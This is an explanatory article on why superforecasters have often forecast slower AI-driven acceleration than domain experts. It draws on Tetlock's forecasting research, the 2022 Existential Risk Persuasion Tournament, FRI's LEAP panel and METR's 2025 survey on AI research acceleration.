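# Why superforecasters expect slower AI-driven acceleration than domain experts

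## Who the two groups are and what they are asked to forecast

Since 2022, researchers have asked superforecasters and domain experts the same questions about the future of artificial intelligence (AI). Superforecasters have unusually accurate records of predicting world events, mostly political and economic ones that play out within about a year. The domain experts specialize in AI itself, its economics or its policy. The questions cover how fast AI will speed up research, take over work and raise economic growth, and superforecasters have often, but not always, given lower numbers. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which ran or co-ran most of these comparisons, reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that the two groups tend to forecast similar progress, and that where they disagree, the experts tend to expect more.

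Much of the dispute is about acceleration, meaning a rise in the rate of progress. A technology that improves by 10 per cent every year is progressing but not accelerating. It accelerates if the gain is 15 per cent next year and 25 per cent the year after.

### Where superforecasters came from

The idea of a superforecaster grew out of research showing that experts often forecast poorly. Between 1984 and 2003 the psychologist Philip Tetlock, now FRI's chief scientist, ran a series of small forecasting tournaments in which 284 experts, including government officials, professors and journalists, made about 28,000 predictions. Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, describes a typical question, which asked the expert to divide ten points among three possible outcomes, such as economic growth below 1.75 per cent, between 1.75 and 3.25 per cent, or above 3.25 per cent. The baseline for such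 questions is random guessing, which Tetlock and Gardner, in *How to See the Future and Know It When You See It*, liken to a chimpanzee throwing darts. The experts were often only slightly more accurate than chance, as Tetlock recounts in *Defining and Assessing Good Judgment*, and they usually lost to simple formulas that projected the recent past forward.

Experts' style of thinking made the difference to how well they forecast. Tetlock borrowed the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's terms, calling experts who explain most things by one big theory "hedgehogs" and those who draw on many smaller theories "foxes". The hedgehogs did worse, especially on long-range forecasts in their own speciality. AI surveys ask AI experts for the same kind of forecast, though AI experts may not be hedgehogs. *Overcoming Our Aversion to Acknowledging Our Ignorance* (Gardner and Tetlock, 2011) reports that returns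 to expertise diminish beyond roughly the level of an attentive reader of a good newspaper, after which a doctorate or professorship adds almost nothing to predictive accuracy.

Experts forecast badly but other people did worse, as Collins notes in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment*, so the summary people often give, "experts can't predict", is too strong. The questions dealt with politics and economics and did not ask engineers about a technology they were building, so the result applies to AI only by analogy.

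In 2011 the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), a research agency of the US intelligence community, began a four-year geopolitical forecasting tournament among five university groups. Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led the winning group, the Good Judgment Project, which recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and science blogs. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports on the first two years. The volunteers put probabilities on 199 outcomes, such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 1 January 2012. They could revise a forecast until the question closed. Questions stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 days at most.

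The organisers graded everyone by the Brier score. For each possible outcome, it squares the gap between the stated probability and the result (1 if that outcome occurred, 0 if it did not), then adds the squares, so that 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible. This penalises confident errors heavily. A forecaster who gives an event 90 per cent scores 0.02 if it happens and 1.62 if it does not, while someone who always answers 50 per cent scores 0.5.

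After the first year, Mellers and her colleagues selected the 60 best performers, about the top 2 per cent, as the first superforecasters and placed them in five teams of twelve. If these forecasters had merely been lucky, their scores should have drifted back towards the average in the second year, but they did not. In the first week a question was open, the superforecasters averaged 0.25, while the other groups averaged between 0.38 and 0.46. In the last week, they averaged 0.07, against 0.16 to 0.26 for the other groups. Some of this advantage probably came from working in teams, which had made ordinary volunteers more accurate too.

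The name "superforecaster" suggests more than the method can deliver. Scott Alexander pointed out on Slate Star Codex in 2016 that 2 per cent of forecasters will always be in the top 2 per cent. The label marks a cut-off on a scale, and there is no evidence that the people above it are a separate kind. Superforecasters are also far from perfect. Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, cites an FRI index on which a perfect forecaster would score 100 and a person who calls everything a coin-toss would score 50. The typical superforecaster scores 68.9, and ordinary human forecasts average 62.8.

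People can now also become superforecasters through Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site that gives the title to its most accurate users. The site is run by Good Judgment Inc., which Tetlock and Mellers founded in 2015, as Krueger recounts in *Getting It Righter*. But most superforecasters still come from the IARPA tournament, according to Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*. Those forecasters earned the title between 2011 and 2015 on questions about world affairs, and it is disputed whether skill at forecasting three months ahead carries over to forecasting thirty years ahead.

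Domain experts don't have to pass a comparable test, and the meaning of the term varies between studies. *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, on FRI's 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), uses it for specialists in various threats to humanity. METR (2025), a research organisation that measures the abilities of AI systems, used it for eight people who specialise in forecasting AI. Karger and colleagues recruited economists, staff of AI companies and policy researchers. Reported expert opinion can therefore shift because a study invited more economists, even if no one changed their mind.

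### Research speed, automation and growth

A forecast of "slow acceleration" might be an answer to any of three questions, and public argument tends to run them together.

One question is whether AI speeds up AI research. Some experts expect a feedback loop in which AI helps to build better AI, which then does the research even faster. Another is whether AI takes over tasks that people do now. On this question, Karger and colleagues asked their respondents what AI systems would be able to do, not what people would use them for. They counted an ability as achieved only if an AI system could exercise it as cheaply and reliably as a person, and they warned that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting a new tool into old routines could delay its use. For example, law firms might still employ many paralegals when an AI system can already do everything a paralegal does.

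The remaining question is whether economic growth will rise. Growth is usually measured as the yearly change in gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything a country produces. In the United States, it has recently averaged about 2.4 per cent.

A forecaster can, without contradiction, expect AI to halve the time a laboratory needs to develop its next AI model and expect GDP to keep growing at 2.5 per cent. AI laboratories employ a tiny part of the workforce, and better models do not do physical work such as laying bricks or turning patients over in bed. Power stations take years to build, and most firms are slow to reorganise around a new tool.

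Many economists hold a similar position, though about AI's abilities in general rather than research speed. In the study by Karger and colleagues, the average economist put the chance of moderate or rapid AI progress by 2030 at 61 per cent, yet the median forecast was for economic growth to stay near its recent rate. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a short companion to the paper, collects their reasons. Some pointed to electricity, cars and personal computers, each of which spread widely decades before productivity rose. Others cited shortages of chips and energy, or an ageing population.

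A forecaster could also expect the opposite, that growth will rise because firms learn to use the AI they already have, while AI research goes no faster. People disagree about how closely the questions are linked. METR gave this disagreement as a reason for its survey, noting that there are grounds for thinking automated AI research would transform the economy, but some people doubt it. So a gap between the two groups on research speed would not show that they differ about growth.

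### Probabilities, medians and conditions

When a forecaster gives an event a probability of 20 per cent, one outcome cannot prove her wrong. Her forecasts are good if about one in five of the events she gives 20 per cent happen. Checking this requires many questions with known outcomes, but most of the big questions about AI concern 2030, 2050 or later.

For a quantity such as growth, each forecaster gives a median, the value she thinks the truth is as likely to exceed as to fall short of. Researchers then usually take the median of the group's answers, the middle one when they are ranked. This keeps extreme answers from distorting the result, but it also hides them, so the group's median can be low even when a sizeable minority expects explosive growth. If five people forecast growth of 2, 2, 3, 5 and 20 per cent, the group's median is 3 per cent and its mean is 6.4 per cent.

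A conditional forecast predicts one event on the assumption that another has happened. Karger and colleagues described three scenarios for 2030, with slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. They asked how likely each scenario was and, as a conditional forecast, how fast the economy would grow in each.

| Forecaster | Chance of rapid AI progress | Growth if rapid | Growth if not | Overall expectation |
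|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | 40% | 6% | 2% | 3.6% |
| Ben | 10% | 6% | 2% | 2.4% |
| Clara | 40% | 3% | 2% | 2.4% |

The overall figure is the average of the two growth rates, weighted by how likely each world is. For Ann, it is 0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 2 = 3.6. Ben and Clara arrive at the same number as each other, but Ben disagrees with Ann about AI, while Clara disagrees with her about economics. News of a laboratory breakthrough should therefore change Ben's forecast a good deal and Clara's hardly at all. One drawback of the method is that nobody can score a conditional forecast unless its condition comes true.

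### The outside view and the inside view

A couple want to know how long their new kitchen will take. Their builder adds up the steps: two weeks to strip out the old kitchen, one for pipes and wiring, two for the units and one to paint. His answer of six weeks is an inside view, a forecast from a causal account of the particular case. The couple then ask ten neighbours who have had kitchens put in, and the typical answer is eleven weeks. This is an outside view, a forecast from the record of similar cases. The builder's plan may contain no mistakes, but it allows no time for problems such as a worktop arriving cracked, whereas the neighbours' eleven weeks include whatever went wrong for them.

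The ten kitchens are a reference class, the past cases a forecaster chooses for comparison. The base rate is how often something happened within that class. The forecast depends on choosing the class well, and the neighbours' experience may mislead if this kitchen comes prefabricated. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023) acknowledge in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* that good reference classes are hard to find in world politics. An analyst of the Syrian civil war can compare it with earlier civil wars, but there are few of them and they differ widely. AI presents the same difficulty, perhaps in a worse form. The record of past inventions suggests slow economic effects, while recent AI test scores suggest fast improvement, and a forecaster who extrapolates from either is taking an outside view.

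The Good Judgment Project taught volunteers to take the outside view by looking for comparison classes and historical trends. This was part of its probability training, which took about 45 minutes, as Mellers, Stone and colleagues (2015) describe in *The Psychology of Intelligence Analysis*. Over the four years, training made forecasters between 6 and 11 per cent more accurate than untrained ones. The habit is common among superforecasters but does not define them, because the first sixty included the five best from every experimental condition, including some that offered no training.

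### Five proposed explanations

Five explanations are on offer for why superforecasters so often give the lower numbers.

- The two groups may read the same question differently, so that part of the gap concerns the meaning of words such as "automate" or "transform".
- Superforecasters may lean on base rates from economic history, in which growth seldom departs from its trend for long.
- They may distrust forecasts of sudden change, and arguments in which many steps must all hold.
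- The way people enter each group, and what they can see from inside it, may push AI experts towards high numbers and superforecasters towards low ones.
- Superforecasters may know too little about the technology to judge how fast it is moving.

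## How large the gap is, and where it disappears

Most of the direct comparisons come from two FRI projects: the XPT of 2022 and the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey that began in 2025. In the XPT, AI specialists thought artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do the full range of intellectual work people do, nine times as likely by 2030 as superforecasters did. In LEAP the two groups have usually given similar answers, and by the spring of 2026 the superforecasters' median date for AGI was slightly the earlier one. The main medians, in order of date, are these:

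| Study and date | Experts asked | Question | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XPT, June–October 2022 | 5 AI specialists | Chance of AGI by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| XPT | 23–24 from all fields | Year of "advanced AI" | 2060 | 2046 |
| XPT | All fields | Chance that world output grows over 15% in a year by 2100 | 2.75% | 19% |
| XPT follow-up survey, November 2022–February 2023 | 23 AI specialists | The same | 3% | 5% |
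| LEAP waves 1–3, 2025 | LEAP panel | Driverless share of US ride-hailing trips, end of 2030 | 8% | 20% |
| LEAP waves 1–3 | LEAP panel | Share of new US drug sales from AI-discovered drugs, 2040 | 45% | 25% |
| LEAP wave 4, November–December 2025 | LEAP panel | Capacity of very large data centres, end of 2030 | 86 GW | 92 GW |
| LEAP wave 5, published February 2026 | LEAP panel | Year AI beats superforecasters on a forecasting test | 2028 | 2030 |
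| LEAP wave 8, April–May 2026 | LEAP panel | Year of AGI, if before 2100 | 2047 | 2050 |
| LEAP wave 8 | LEAP panel | Year AI does eight-hour software tasks with 80% success | 2028 | 2030 |
| LEAP wave 9, May–June 2026 | LEAP panel | Chance of a major AI-driven harm by 2050 | 70% | 62% |

Two other surveys from these years covered narrower subjects. METR's 2025 pilot asked about the acceleration of AI research. In the 2026 economic survey by Karger and colleagues, the median respondent in every group expected growth of about 2.5 per cent.

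### The 2022 tournament

The XPT brought together 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, according to Bridget Williams, who wrote up some of the results with FRI. Rose Hadshar, who wrote up the AI forecasts, reverses the two numbers, but she also reports that 88 superforecasters answered one of the questions, so Williams's version must be right. Because the experts included specialists in threats other than AI, such as nuclear war and pandemics, FRI gives separate figures for all experts and for those forecasting in their own field.

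FRI designed the tournament to make the groups argue with each other. Participants first forecast alone and wrote down their reasons. They then discussed the questions in separate teams of superforecasters and experts, and after that in mixed teams. In the fourth stage, they read another team's summary of its arguments and could revise their forecasts again. FRI offered prizes for persuasive reasons as well as rewards for accuracy. Yet *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion moved neither group materially. Unfamiliarity with each other's arguments therefore doesn't explain the gap.

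Forecasters in the XPT estimated the probability that the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who has written at length about superintelligent machines, would affirm that AGI existed by a given year. The median superforecaster gave 1 per cent for 2030, 20.5 per cent for 2050 and about 75 per cent for 2100. The AI specialists gave 9, 46 and 87 per cent. The groups disagreed a great deal about whether AGI would come soon, but not very much about whether it would come this century.

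The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the 1 and 9 per cent figures again, among the forecasts that fall due in 2030. They deserve less weight than they tend to get, because only five AI specialists answered, and one or two different recruits could have moved the median a long way. Among experts from all fields, still only 12 to 15 people, the median for 2030 drops to 3 per cent, but the median for 2050 stays at about 46 per cent.

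More people answered a question about "advanced AI", which the XPT defined by a list of tests. A single system had to pass for human in a two-hour conversation with a questioner trying to expose it as a machine, answer questions across many fields, solve job-interview programming problems, and learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* from the equivalent of 100 hours of play or less. The superforecasters' median year was 2060, with a 90 per cent range of 2035 to 2120. The experts' median was 2046, with a range of 2029 to 2097. The fourteen-year gap between the medians is small compared with the uncertainty in either group's forecast.

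#### Explosive growth

In the XPT question closest to economic acceleration, participants estimated the probability that, by 2100, world output in some year would be more than 15 per cent above its highest level in any earlier year. Comparing with the earlier peak rules out a mere rebound from a slump. Superforecasters gave a probability of 2.75 per cent and experts gave 19 per cent, about seven times as high.

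FRI asked the same question again in a survey after the tournament, and many more experts answered it. The superforecasters' forecast hardly changed, at 3 per cent. The median was 10 per cent among 58 experts and 5 per cent among the 23 AI specialists. Five of those specialists had also answered during the tournament, when their median was 25 per cent. The gap between AI specialists and superforecasters therefore shrank from 22 percentage points to 2.

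The simplest explanation for the fall is that the few experts who chose to answer this question in the tournament took explosive growth unusually seriously. Unlike the tournament, the survey offered no rewards for accuracy and no discussion, which may also have mattered. Events in AI cannot account for the fall. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, while the survey was running, and that should, if anything, have raised the numbers.

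FRI also asked how likely "transformative AI" was by 2070, and defined it as the same event, a year in which world output is more than 15 per cent above its earlier peak. The AI specialists gave 15 per cent for 2070 but 5 per cent for 2100. An event cannot be less likely by 2100 than by 2070, so some of them presumably responded to the name and skipped the definition. Superforecasters made the same mistake on a smaller scale, with 3.8 per cent for 2070 and 3 per cent for 2100. The gap between the groups on this event is 2 points on the 2100 question and about 11 on the 2070 question.

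#### Danger, and other technologies

The XPT's evidence is firmer on how dangerous AI will be, a question that 88 superforecasters and 29 AI specialists answered. Hadshar reports that the superforecasters' median probability of AI causing human extinction by 2100 was 0.38 per cent, while the specialists' was 3 per cent. Timing does not seem to be the main reason for this gap. When the later survey told respondents to assume that AGI had arrived by 2070, the superforecasters' median was 1 per cent and the specialists' was 6 per cent.

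Nobody will be able to check these forecasts for decades, so FRI rewarded participants for predicting what the others would forecast, a method called reciprocal scoring. Superforecasters did better at it, and within both groups the people with higher scores gave lower estimates of risk. This may not be a good reason to trust the low estimates, because the superforecasters were better only at predicting one another, not at predicting what experts would say. As Hadshar points out, superforecasters are a fairly small social group who have spent a lot of time discussing forecasts together.

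The superforecasters were also more cautious about technologies that had little to do with AI. They put the chance of a life-sustaining space colony by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the experts put it at 12.5 per cent. They expected machines to capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while climate experts expected 0.60 million. The two groups disagreed most about AI, but an explanation that applied only to AI would not account for these other differences.

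### A much larger panel of experts

LEAP surveys 339 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues sought out prominent experts whom policymakers would be likely to consult (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025). The surveys began in June 2025 and are due to run for three years, with some questions repeated so that FRI can see who changes their mind.

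Murphy and colleagues found that superforecasters and domain experts were "largely aligned" over the first three waves. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's launch post, the two groups were statistically indistinguishable on 69 per cent of the forecasts that bear on AI progress. Superforecasters expected less progress than experts on 26 per cent and more on 4 per cent.

With only 60 superforecasters, a moderate difference may not be statistically significant, so forecasts described as "indistinguishable" may still differ. The number and direction of the significant differences are more informative. If the groups held the same views, chance alone would make about 5 per cent of comparisons significant, and superforecasters would be higher about as often as lower. When FRI compared groups such as economists and computer scientists, or industry staff and policy people, it found significant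 differences in 7.8 per cent of cases, close to the rate expected by chance. Superforecasters differed significantly from experts nearly four times as often, and almost always in the same direction. So there was a real gap in 2025, but it was small on most questions.

Driverless cars are FRI's main example of superforecasters expecting less than experts. They provided 0.27 per cent of US ride-hailing trips in late 2024, and for the end of 2030 the median expert expected 20 per cent and the median superforecaster 8 per cent. Even 8 per cent would be a thirtyfold increase in six years, so it would be odd to call the superforecasters sceptics on this evidence. They also expected AI to use less electricity and have less effect on society than experts did. But they expected more from drug discovery, where they thought AI-discovered drugs would bring in 45 per cent of the sales of newly approved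 drugs in 2040, compared with the experts' 25 per cent.

Wave 4, at the end of 2025, produced mostly small differences between the two groups. The data-centre question covered sites large enough to use as much electricity as 100,000 households. These sites had a total capacity of 36 gigawatts in 2024. The two groups' forecasts for 2030, 86 and 92 gigawatts, were statistically indistinguishable, and both were more than double the 2024 figure. FRI also asked when three companies with no more than five full-time employees would each report a value of at least $10 billion. Superforecasters said 2033 and experts said 2032.

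The two groups differed more on hiring. People with a year's experience or less make up about 7 per cent of new hires at the fifteen top technology companies, down from 15 per cent in 2019 and 2023. The median expert expected 7.8 per cent in 2040, and the median superforecaster 10 per cent. Some respondents explained their forecasts by the state of the economy and did not mention AI, so the higher figure does not necessarily reflect doubt that AI will replace junior staff.

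The written reasons in wave 4 also showed that forecasters could give the same number for different reasons. Some attributed high company valuations and data centre construction to a bubble, while others thought AI agents would let companies earn far more without hiring, the Forecasting Research Institute reports. Superforecasters also disagreed widely among themselves. On a test of very hard programming problems, the median expert expected the best AI system to score 33 per cent by the end of 2030, while a quarter of superforecasters expected at least 60 per cent.

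### Questions on which superforecasters expect more

The first clear reversal of 2026 came on a question about forecasting. ForecastBench compares the forecasting accuracy of AI systems with a score set by superforecasters in 2024. In wave 5, superforecasters' median estimate of when AI would beat that score was 2028, compared with 2030 for experts and 2033 for the public. FRI described the superforecasters as the "most bullish" group.

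Good Judgment, the company that sells superforecasters' services, rejected the description. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes respondents who expected AI to win early because of how the test works. The human score is fixed, many questions concern weather, sport or financial data, and new AI systems take the test every two weeks, so one may eventually pass by luck. The objection is sound, although the company has an interest in the matter. A superforecaster can give an early date for a milestone because she thinks reaching it means little, and the median date doesn't show which superforecasters reasoned this way.

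The wave 8 results are harder to explain away like this. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) uses a demanding definition of AGI: a commercially available system that outperforms 90 per cent of the professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. FRI asked how likely it was that more than half of LEAP's panellists would agree, before 2100, that such a system existed. Superforecasters and experts both gave 80 per cent. Assuming the panel did agree by then, the median year was 2047 for superforecasters and 2050 for experts.

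A difference of three years is small compared with the experts' own uncertainty. They saw a 25 per cent chance of AGI by 2039 and a 75 per cent chance by 2065. At least in these two samples, superforecasters do not expect AGI much later than experts do, but the difference is too small to support the claim that they now expect it sooner.

The other reversal in wave 8 was in forecasts of METR's time horizon. This is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. When FRI opened the survey in April 2026, the longest horizon at 80 per cent success was 1.5 hours. Superforecasters expected it to reach 3.5 hours by the end of the year, and experts expected 3.4. But the median superforecaster expected it to reach eight hours by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the public by 2037.

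These answers imply different speeds. Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours between April and December is more than a doubling in about eight months. Reaching eight hours takes only a little more than one further doubling, but the experts allowed three or four years for it and the superforecasters one or two. The medians come from separate questions, so they may not describe any one person's view, but both groups appear to have expected progress to slow after 2026, with the experts expecting the larger slowdown.

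Superforecasters also gave a higher probability than experts in wave 9, when asked whether AI would drive an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives medians of 70 per cent for superforecasters, 62 for experts and 35 for the public. This is consistent with the XPT, where superforecasters thought extinction much less likely than the specialists did, because an accident at a power station could meet the wave 9 threshold without any great advance in AI. In the same wave, superforecasters and experts both gave a 50 per cent chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030.

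Wave 10, from June and July 2026, still shows a trace of the older pattern. FRI asked about deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria under different assumptions about AI. The median expert expected 1.65 million deaths in 2050 if AI progress was slow and 500,000 if it was rapid. FRI's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that superforecasters also expected fewer deaths with rapid progress, but that the speed of AI made less difference to their forecasts. Clara and Ann had this kind of disagreement, about what AI would do to the world once it arrived. The driverless-car forecasts may reflect the same thing, since putting cars on the road takes permits and factories as well as software. The drug forecasts do not fit this explanation, so it would be rash to conclude that superforecasters now doubt only AI's effects and no longer its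 abilities.

Superforecasters and domain experts did not differ on how much people will value AI. Both groups thought that the average American chatbot user would want about $450 to give up AI for a month in 2026, and that the figure would reach $1,500 by 2030 if progress was rapid.

### Changed minds and changed samples

The best evidence that the gap has narrowed comes from a question FRI asked in the summer of 2025 and again in wave 8. It used the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, and level 8 a "technology of the century", such as electricity. Agriculture is at level 9, and level 10 covers changes as large as the rise of humans. Respondents divided 100 per cent among the levels according to how likely they thought AI was to be at each in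 2040. FRI then calculated an average, so a forecast split evenly between levels 7 and 8 would score 7.5.

Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The gap between them therefore shrank from 0.36 to 0.17 of a level in nine months. Superforecasters most often thought "technology of the decade" was the most likely level in the first survey, but "technology of the century" in the second. Experts most often chose "technology of the century" both times. The public's average barely changed, from 7.18 to 7.25.

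FRI compared the same people over time, so a change in who took part cannot explain the result. But most participants moved little. About three quarters ended within one level of where they had started, while 15 per cent moved up by more than a level and 11 per cent moved down by as much.

The change since 2022 is larger and harder to interpret, because both the people and the questions are different. A rough comparison is possible for AGI. In the XPT, superforecasters gave it a 20.5 per cent chance by 2050. In LEAP, they gave it an 80 per cent chance this century and, if it did come, an even chance of arriving by 2047, which implies about a 40 per cent chance by then, roughly double the earlier estimate. The same calculation for LEAP's experts gives about 40 per cent by 2050, slightly below the 45.5 per cent from the XPT's experts, even though AI had improved greatly in the meantime. Multiplying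 medians is crude, and the two definitions of AGI differ, but most likely superforecasters raised their forecasts while FRI replaced a handful of tournament volunteers with a broader and more cautious set of experts.

Any explanation of the gap therefore has to account for why it was wide between superforecasters and the XPT's few AI specialists, slight across most of LEAP, and shrinking among people who answered LEAP twice. A fixed trait of superforecasters could not produce that pattern on its own, because superforecasters changed their forecasts the most in 2025 and 2026. The choice of experts cannot fully explain the gap either, because FRI drew LEAP's expert panel from four professions, and superforecasters were still lower than that panel on 26 per cent of LEAP's early forecasts and higher on only 4 per cent.

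## Whether the two groups answer the same question

A survey might ask when AI will have automated computer programming. One forecaster pictures a system that writes most of the code while people check it, and answers 2027. Another pictures software companies with no programmers at all, and answers 2045. They might expect the same future. If superforecasters tend to read such terms strictly and domain experts loosely, part of the gap between their forecasts comes from different definitions, and it should shrink when a survey defines its terms precisely.

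A confusing question produces a gap between the two groups' forecasts only if the groups misread it differently. If everyone misreads it in the same way, both sets of forecasts shift together. The reasons forecasters write down therefore matter as much as their numbers, because they can show how each group read the question.

The closest thing to a test is a pilot survey that METR ran with FRI and reported in *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* (2025). Ten superforecasters and eight experts took part. METR invited the experts for their experience in AI research or AI forecasting. It gave all participants a detailed definition of acceleration and asked them to explain their forecasts. The sample is very small, and METR calls the results only suggestive, though the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites them.

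### What threefold acceleration means

METR chose effective compute as the single quantity to represent AI progress. Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of calculations, called compute. Models improve when developers use more compute or find better algorithms that get more out of the same amount. Effective compute combines the two. *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation from the research organisation Epoch AI, defines it as the number of calculations adjusted for how much more each one achieves as algorithms improve.

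METR measures growth in effective compute by comparing an earlier model with a better, later one. It asks how many times the earlier model's compute developers would have needed to match the later model using the earlier model's generation of algorithms, given about three months to adapt those algorithms to the extra compute. If the later model used twice the compute, and its algorithms needed half as much compute for the same result, effective compute grew fourfold.

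Participants then estimated the probability that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024. At that rate, progress that used to take a year would take four months.

Because growth compounds, fitting six years of growth into two requires a much larger speedup than the word "threefold" suggests. If effective compute grew tenfold every year from 2018 to 2024, it grew a millionfold over those six years. To grow a millionfold in two years, it would have to grow a thousandfold each year. A participant who took threefold acceleration to mean that tenfold annual growth becomes thirtyfold would be imagining a far smaller increase, since two years of thirtyfold growth come to only 900-fold.

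The bar also depends on what a forecaster believes about past growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses an estimate of thirtyfold growth a year, which includes post-training (further training and other improvements made after a model's main training run). If growth had been that fast throughout the six years, it would total about 730 millionfold, and meeting the bar would require 27,000-fold growth a year. But if growth averaged tenfold a year until 2024 and has since risen to thirtyfold, progress is already about half as fast as the question requires. Two forecasters who agree about the next few years can therefore give different answers because they disagree about the past.

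The two-year period must also end before 2029, so it has to begin by the start of 2027, less than a year and a half after METR published the results. Someone who expects AI research to triple in speed in 2029 should give a probability close to zero. A forecaster who gives a low probability may therefore still expect acceleration later.

METR could not remove all judgement from the definition, because no single test suits both a very weak model and a very strong one. Earlier researchers often compared models by how well they predict text, but this misses gains from post-training, such as those in reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. METR instead asked participants to imagine a panel of experts comparing the models' economic value. METR still found signs in the written reasons that some participants had understood the concepts differently.

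### Forecasts of acceleration

The median expert put the chance of threefold acceleration at 20 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 8 per cent. Both groups thought that a sharp acceleration in physical computing power was unlikely and that post-training was the part of AI development most likely to speed up, so they seem to have had broadly the same process in mind.

METR then asked participants to assume that AI systems had done better than human researchers at open-ended projects lasting a month. Under that assumption, the experts' median forecast was 20.5 per cent and the superforecasters' was 18 per cent, so the gap fell from 12 percentage points to 2.5. The two groups probably agreed on what such abilities would lead to and disagreed about how likely AI was to have them in time, like Ann and Ben in the first section's example, who differed only about how fast AI would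 improve. If the groups had meant different things by threefold acceleration, there would be no reason for an assumption about AI's abilities to narrow the gap.

METR concludes that seeing how AI performs on month-long projects would settle most of the disagreement about acceleration. The experts' forecasts fit this conclusion less well than the superforecasters' do, because they hardly changed when the experts assumed that AI would succeed. By the same weighted averaging as in Ann's growth forecast, someone who says 20 per cent overall and 20.5 per cent if AI succeeds must think either that success is almost certain or that it makes almost no difference. For someone who says 8 per cent overall and 18 per cent if AI succeeds, success can be at most 44 per cent likely. This rule need not hold for group medians, since the median forecaster can be a different person on each question, so the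 experts may not have held either view.

Another condition used RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks that take a person about a day. Both groups thought a score above human level would tell them little about acceleration, because many participants already expected one by 2027. One participant described superhuman coding as "essentially the baseline scenario". Another gave such a score at least a 50 per cent chance but suspected that developers would train their systems for the test, perhaps unintentionally. A third thought the tasks left out novelty and open-ended planning, which matter most for speeding up research. The contrast with the month-long projects somewhat supports METR's view that the length of task AI can handle is a useful warning sign.

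The groups still disagreed under a third condition, that a panel of experts had agreed AI could replace human researchers. The domain experts then thought threefold acceleration more likely than not, while some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. Those superforecasters may have thought that scarce chips would still hold back research, however many AI researchers there were. They may also have distrusted the panel, and so learned less from its agreement than forecasters who trusted it. The wording of the condition could therefore account for part of the difference, though METR's figures do not show how much.

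### Forecasts of what acceleration would do

The two groups' forecasts in the pilot differed most on questions about society. METR asked about four extreme events that it chose as signs of very rapid growth or serious instability. They included world energy consumption doubling within a year, energy consumption halving within a year, and disasters on the scale of COVID-19. For every event, the experts' median forecast was above 18 per cent and the superforecasters' was below 0.5 per cent, at least a 36-fold difference.

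Participants forecast the same events again, assuming that AI progress had accelerated threefold or tenfold. Both groups raised their probabilities by similar proportions, but the gap remained. If both had tripled their forecasts, for example, a superforecaster would have gone from 0.4 to 1.2 per cent and an expert from 18 to 54 per cent.

The assumption of threefold acceleration is easier to misread than the question about energy consumption, which governments and international agencies measure every year. According to METR, experts generally took threefold acceleration to imply AGI, which they expected to change energy consumption massively. Superforecasters were split on whether that much acceleration did imply AGI, so some of them were forecasting the consequences of a less capable technology than the experts had in mind.

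This difference cannot explain the whole gap. With ten superforecasters, the median lies halfway between the fifth and sixth answers. If five of them had pictured AGI and agreed with the experts about its effects, giving 40 per cent, and the other five had given 0.4 per cent, the median would have risen to about 20 per cent. METR found that it rose very little. Three or four superforecasters could still have agreed with the experts without affecting the median. But the written reasons suggest that the two groups also disagreed about AGI's effects, because superforecasters doubted that even AGI would cause such events, citing technical and physical barriers and expecting people to intervene. On this question they were closer to Clara, who accepted Ann's view of AI but expected it to change the economy less.

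All these medians depend heavily on who took part, because the groups were small and, as METR warns, participants disagreed by several orders of magnitude on several questions. If the eight experts had answered 1, 3, 8, 15, 25, 40, 60 and 80 per cent, for example, their median would have been 20. Replacing the person who said 80 with someone who said 2 would have lowered it to 11.5 and removed most of the gap with the superforecasters. The gap on extreme events is much wider, but finding it on all four questions adds less support than four independent results would, because the same eighteen people answered each question.

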